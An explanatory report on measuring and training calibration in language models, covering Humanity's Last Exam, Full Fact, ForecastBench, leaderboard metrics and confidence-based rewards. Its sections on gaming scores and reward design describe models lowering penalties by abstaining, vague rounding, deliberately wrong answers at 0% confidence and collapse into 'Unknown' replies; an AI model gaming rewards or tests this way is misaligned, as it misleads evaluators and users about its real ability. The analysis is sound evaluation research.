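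### Calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

In AA-Omniscience, the only sign of a model's confidence is whether it answers. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, are instead prompted to give a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A second model judges whether the answer matches the key.

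To compute the *calibration error*, the operators group answers with similar stated confidence. If group *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, an average confidence of *P*ₖ and a share *f*ₖ of right answers, then

calibration error = √[Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²].

The root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the miscalibration term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and 30% confidence to another 100, of which 30 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 40 points and zero, which gives a calibration error of 28%.

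In the first results, the eight models that Phan and colleagues tested got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions right, with calibration errors from 73% to 89%. By late 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 54.8% accurate, with a calibration error of 39%. The second was 46.5% accurate, but its calibration error was only 20%.

Some of the improvement could have come simply from models stating lower confidence. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated confidence with random numbers between 0% and 100%.

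| Model | Right | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

OpenAI's o3 had by far the lowest error, but it did not do significantly better than random numbers, and Han and colleagues found no strong link between its confidence and its accuracy. On easy arithmetic problems o3 was underconfident: its confidence averaged 84%, but it got 97% right. Its calibration error on these problems fell from 24% to 9% when the researchers asked it to explain its confidence, even though it didn't provide an explanation. A developer or tester can therefore change the result considerably by rewording the prompt.

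Scale Labs calls calibration error important but ranks models by accuracy. Calibration error would make a poor ranking by itself. The entry in twentieth place, whose figures match those of o3, would move up to second, ahead of a model that answers more than twice as many questions correctly. The leaderboard also lists no calibration error for two of its 55 entries, including one of the newest, so it could not rank them by that measure.

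The operators could still rank models on both knowledge and confidence, for example with University College London's marking scheme, because they already collect the necessary data. Such a ranking would need a very accurate answer key, and the questions have had to be corrected repeatedly. Scale Labs reports that a community programme found errors before the set was finalised in April 2025, and that work on a corrected version continued into September 2026.

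### Full Fact's repeated questions

Few chatbot users ask for a percentage, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact assesses ordinary replies instead. According to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity asks leading models the same questions every day and judges the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether the model communicates uncertainty and admits its limits.

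The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of chatbot replies to 22 questions, some simple and some about contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. The confidence problem in the report's subtitle arose when chatbots left out necessary qualifications. Some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A few answers were also clearly inconsistent.

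Asking a chatbot the same question every day can expose overconfidence without requiring it to state a probability. If the facts have not changed and it gives one answer on 70% of days and a contradictory one on the other 30%, it can't be right more than 70% of the time, however sure it sounds. But consistent answers are weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every day. With only 22 questions, the benchmark is better at finding particular faults than at measuring calibration, and expanding it would take a lot of work because replies are checked by hand.

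### Forecasting contests

In forecasting contests, as in weather verification, nobody knows the outcome in advance, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the best-known contest, ForecastBench, in 2024. It regularly generates new questions, some from prediction markets and others from sources such as economic statistics. It ranks models by the Brier score of their probabilities, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each model faced.

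The contest also compares models with human forecasters. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the superforecasters improved on that baseline by 68% and the model by 60%. The institute's straight-line projection was that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have replaced the leading models several times since October 2025, so the gap reported then is not good evidence that skilled humans are still ahead.

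ForecastBench shares the main strengths of the Weather Bureau's programme (many questions, clear outcomes and a proper score) but not its fast feedback. A rain forecast can be scored the next day, but a six-month forecast can't be scored until the six months are over, and by then the developer may have released a new model. A company can quote its score on Humanity's Last Exam on launch day but has to wait for a forecasting record, so forecasting scores are much less useful in advertising.

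On market questions, a model that can see the current price can get a good Brier score by copying it. That would be a legitimate forecast, since the price may well be the best available probability, but the score would be a poor measure of the model's own ability. Using the market price as a baseline would show what the model had added, just as comparing local rain forecasts with the computer guidance showed what the forecasters had added.

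### Who chooses the headline metric

Leaderboard operators often decide which of a benchmark's numbers people see. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, which it uses to announce the leading model. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the index, but uses accuracy (10%) and the "non-hallucination rate" (5%), which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, instead of the benchmark's net score. Another 10% comes from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which requires models to state their confidence but gives points only for right answers.

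In the rest of the index, a failed attempt usually gets the same score as no attempt. For example, one test of office software gives zero to any task in which the model breaks a safety rule. This punishes harmful actions, but a model that declines the task because it expects to break the rule also gets zero.

A reader who sees only such a weighted average can't tell whether a model earned it by knowing more or by guessing less. GPT-5.5, for example, launched with a three-point lead on the Intelligence Index despite a hallucination rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis announced it as the new leading model and disclosed the rate in the last of five "key takeaways". OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5*, cited Artificial Analysis's coding index and described the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of ten evaluations, including AA-Omniscience.

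Developers sometimes publish unflattering error rates. In an April 2025 system card, a technical document that accompanies a release, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 33% of questions in a test about public figures incorrectly, compared with 16% for the older o1. The newer model also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. These figures come closer to measuring calibration than accuracy alone does, but they don't show whether the model was less sure of the answers it got wrong.

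Developers also influence which results are published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous replies, let some developers test several versions and publish only the score they preferred. This raises published scores even if the variants are equally good. If 27 equally good variants each had a score with a standard error of one point, the highest score would be about two points too high on average.

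Early access does not always lead to selective publication. OpenAI let Artificial Analysis test GPT-5.5 at all five effort settings before release, and the model's bad hallucination rate still became public. But a developer's terms can prevent a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

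Fable 5 also refused some prompts under Anthropic's protective policies, and its rank depended on how leaderboards scored those refusals. It came first on the Intelligence Index when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused prompts, but ranked significantly lower where refusals counted as failures. A model that declines a dangerous request is not expressing uncertainty, so a leaderboard that rewards abstention has to distinguish these refusals from abstentions due to uncertainty.

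Buyers know better than a leaderboard operator how much a mistake would harm them, but ready-made rankings may not reflect that. In Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, avoiding invented figures and citations counts for only 5% of an index for finance work. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey is much stricter. It gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. A blank page would also score zero, although a lawyer might prefer it to an invented precedent.

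Governments could require tests that no developer or leaderboard company controls. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was now broad agreement on independent auditors with access to companies' systems. Those auditors would mainly verify safety and measure calibration only if asked.

### How to game each score

A hypothetical model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 60. The table shows its expected results under three policies, with its knowledge unchanged. The last column shows how many points each result contributes to the Intelligence Index, out of a possible 15.

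| Policy | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 48% | 100% | −4 | 4.8 |
| Answer only the 40 | 36% | 6% | 32 | 8.3 |
| Abstain on everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5.0 |

The sensible policy does best on net score here, while the first does best on accuracy and the last on hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%) on the current version of AA-Omniscience, but Artificial Analysis does not list it among the top three on net score. A model that knew almost nothing could get an even lower hallucination rate by abstaining on almost every question.

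The Intelligence Index also favours it, but can slightly penalise a model for a correct answer. If Claude Fable 5.1 had correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, it would have gained 0.10 index points for accuracy but lost 0.11 for non-hallucination, because its wrong answers would have made up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis could fix this by putting the net score into the index, or by dividing wrong answers by all questions.

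Calibration error has a different weakness. If the imaginary model answered every question and always gave 48% confidence, its calibration error would be close to zero. Reporting its actual confidence, 90% for the 40 questions and 20% for the other 60, would not improve that result, but its Brier score would improve from 0.25 to 0.13. However, a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence.

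A model can also avoid a penalty by being vague. AA-Omniscience grades an accurate but imprecise answer as partially correct, which neither earns nor loses points and lowers the hallucination rate. For example, a model asked for the heating value of a type of coke would get this grade for answering "25" instead of 24.8. This is fair to a model that has learned only the rough figure, but a developer could also train a model to round off whenever it was unsure.

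Models can memorise the answers to any benchmark's public questions. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, and found that 86 models' scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that models had not memorised the public questions when the new version launched, though developers had had little time to train on them. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set for detecting memorisation, but Scale Labs does not publish models' scores on it.

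## Training language models on calibrated scores

Developers can train for calibration before leaderboards change. Most current language models go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The developer chooses what to reward and can reward calibrated confidence directly, much as weather modellers do when they train on the CRPS.

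### What later training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a well-known example of calibration weakening during *post-training*, the stages of training that follow pretraining. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its choices were right, but the match was much worse after post-training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already found poor calibration in a model trained on human preferences. A simple, fixed adjustment that made all the model's probabilities less extreme, turning 99% into about 86% on a question with two options, largely fixed the problem on several tests. The paper warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment couldn't undo.

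More recent models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training. Average accuracy on MMLU rose from 68% to 73%, but calibration error rose from 6% to 22%. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without the squaring used for Humanity's Last Exam. The smaller Gemma 3 model got 42% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 42%, the same error it would have if it were certain of every answer.

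The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it gives a more realistic confidence estimate without retraining.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why post-training can make language models overconfident. If a pretrained model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its logarithmic score, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. Training that maximises a reward does not push the model to make this correction. To test this explanation, they drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and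 took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and style of reply, pretrained models that answered directly, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning also made models less calibrated in mathematics. The theory assumes that a model can predict its answer before it starts writing, but on a hard problem it can't. Pretrained models that reasoned were underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right even when many of the 50 attempts gave other answers.

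The type of post-training also affects calibration. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the one trained to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one further trained on preferences did not. Imitation training still uses a logarithmic score. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored calibration in a small Qwen3 model by training it on examples after reinforcement learning.

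Developers may have private test results on their models' calibration, but they rarely publish them. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked through the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere.

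### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the stated confidence, then

reward = *c* − (*p* − *c*)².

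Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table gives the expected reward for several possible responses, including an answer to which the model assigns a 0% chance of being right.

| Answer and stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier penalty alone | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best answer, 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
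| Best answer, 0% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, because the reward is the same whatever confidence it states. The Brier penalty does give it a reason. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the penalty is lowest on average when the model states 60%. But a model trained on the penalty alone can avoid it by giving an obviously wrong answer, such as "banana", with 0% confidence. When the reward and the penalty are combined, the expected score is highest only when the model gives its best answer and states its honest confidence.

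This holds at every level of knowledge. If the answer's real chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

*q* − (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

When the model reports its confidence honestly, the second term is zero and only *q*² remains, which grows with the chance of being right. The model therefore gains from finding a better answer as well as from judging it accurately. The logarithmic score can't simply replace the Brier score here, because its penalties have no limit and can outweigh the one point for being right.

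Because the Brier score weights every confidence threshold equally, Damani's reward amounts to grading each answer at all thresholds at once under the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues. The model counts as abstaining at every threshold above its stated confidence, so it never needs to say "I don't know".

### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, one on mathematics and one on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed at least one necessary paragraph from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions. They then tested each version on its own subject and on other datasets. The "second model" in the table is a separate model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

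| Training | Accuracy, own subject | Calibration error, own subject | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong, second model | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| HotpotQA: Brier term added | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 39% | 47.8% | 45% |
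| Mathematics: right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 26% | 52.5% | 49% |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong, second model | 72.9% | 10% | 52.5% | 33% |
| Mathematics: Brier term added | 72.7% | 10% | 50.9% | 25% |

The model became better calibrated on the subject it was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained on a right-or-wrong reward was asked to think about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37% to 34%. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9% even when told to skip that analysis.

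However, the 3% is less impressive than it looks. Assigning 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would give a Brier score of about 0.235, and the trained model scored 0.21, an improvement of roughly 11%. Its confidence was well calibrated but only moderately useful for telling which answers to trust.

Calibration also transferred weakly to subjects outside the training. Calibration error there was still 21% or 25%, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Starting the mathematics training with 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty reduced the error on other subjects to 18%, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's.

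A later test found a larger drop in accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Accuracy was 40.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 32.8% with Damani's, a difference of about two problems out of 30. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were much closer, at 57.4% and 56.5%.

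Still, Damani's proof only shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, and training may not find it. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. The model's confidence and accuracy tend to rise together, so training it to answer correctly more often also raises its confidence, which needs to fall for the model to become calibrated. They therefore rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and let each reward change only its own part of the reply. Average accuracy rose to 60.8%, with a calibration error of 13%, about the same as with Damani's reward.

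Their confidence reward also has a flaw. It compares the stated confidence with a blend of whether this answer was right and how many of eight attempts were right, using the absolute difference instead of the squared difference. If the two parts of the blend count equally, a model that is right in 60% of its attempts earns the highest average reward by stating 80% confidence. The good results suggest that the model didn't fully learn to exploit this, but it might with longer training.

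### Rewards that teach a model to give up

The balance between the two parts of Damani's reward matters. If the Brier penalty is doubled, an honest answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected reward of *q*(2*q* − 1), which is negative when *q* is below 50%. On those questions the model would do better to write nonsense with 0% confidence, which earns zero. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the break-even point is about 65%.

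In July 2026 Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models really learn to do this. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on several datasets, with these results for accuracy:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
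| Right-or-wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| With Brier penalty (Damani's) | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models trained on a penalty alone collapsed, and some runs ended with replies such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence. The double penalty caused subtler damage on HotpotQA. It reduced accuracy by 16% on the easy questions and 54% on the hard ones, so a developer who tested mainly on easy questions could miss most of the harm.

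The effect on accuracy did not always match the incentive. Despite its bad incentive, the double penalty barely changed accuracy on BigMath, another mathematics dataset, even on hard questions where the model was right less than a third of the time. One reward that Tan and colleagues had proved safe from this kind of gaming still cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%.

They also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Under all of these rewards, a model maximizes its expected score by reporting its honest confidence. The rewards differ in how heavily they penalize small errors in each direction, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction with the lighter penalty. A developer could use this to choose which way a model errs when it can't be calibrated perfectly.

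### Five scoring rules for forecasters

A proper score, such as the Brier score, works as a reward by itself when a model is trained to forecast events. The question fixes the event, as it does for a weather forecaster, so the model can't avoid a penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and assigning it zero probability. A perfect forecaster should report the same probabilities under any proper score, but the choice of score can affect what a model learns from limited training.

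Suppose an event happens. Raising the forecast from 5% to 20% would have improved the Brier score 2.7 times as much as raising it from 60% to 75%, and the logarithmic score 6.2 times as much. Training compares several forecasts of the same event and moves the model towards the better ones, so the choice of score affects which mistakes it corrects most strongly.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compares scoring rules for training a language model to forecast. The team, which included the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, giving it only articles from before each forecast date. They tested it on another 965 questions, of which 28.5% resolved to yes. They used the Brier score, the logarithmic score, the spherical score, which like the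 Brier score limits the penalty for a mistake, and two "beta" scores. One beta score puts most weight on low probabilities and the other on probabilities near 50%.

The table measures skill relative to a constant forecast of 28.5%. The last column shows the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't.

| Training reward | Brier score | Skill | Calibration error | Ranked correctly |
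|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 9% | 11.0% | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 19% | 5.7% | 75.1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 19% | 4.3% | 74.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 18% | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 18% | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 15% | 9.5% | 73.7% |

Training on any of the five scores improved the forecasts. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but only by 0.0005, and the model trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error.

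The models differed more in the kinds of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate *bias* (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), *information* (how well forecasts follow what happens) and *noise* (variation unrelated to the outcome). The Brier-trained model improved mainly by gaining information, while the log-trained model had the least noise of the five. Someone who acts on a single forecast might therefore prefer the log-trained model. Noise matters less to someone who can average many forecasts. The Brier-trained model's extra information would help more in deciding which of several risks to look at first.

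The main comparison trained each model only once, so luck may explain some of the differences. When the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with three random starts, the small gaps in overall performance were unstable, but the contrast between information and noise remained. The experiment covered only one base model and one set of news questions. Some models wrote up to seven times as much as others before answering, so they used different amounts of computing.

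### Mistaken graders and cautious wording

Events settle whether a forecast was right, but other rewards depend on a grader, so a model learns to predict the grader's verdict. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact match, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong, and an honest model should have lowered its confidence to allow for that. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a model that is 95% likely to be right gets the highest expected reward by stating 86% confidence. A grader that tends to accept long, wrong answers would instead make the model overconfident. Tan and colleagues list grading errors among the limitations of their work, along with the assumption that every answer is wholly right or wholly wrong.

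Open-ended requests often have no answer key, so developers ask people to choose between replies and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models by attaching a high confidence rating to one copy of a reply and a low rating to another. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, even when people had rejected the reply.

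Human raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that they slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, but marked down expressions of uncertainty. Reward models learn this bias, and according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), they can give a statement a negative reward merely because its wording is tentative. If a developer trains a model on a calibrated score and then on human preferences, the second stage could therefore undo some of the calibration gained in the first.

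Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on the replies people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. On school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model trained with this reward model had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained the ordinary way. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that the reply people chose deserves confidence, so when raters choose a fluent but mistaken reply, it will train the model to be confident in the mistake.
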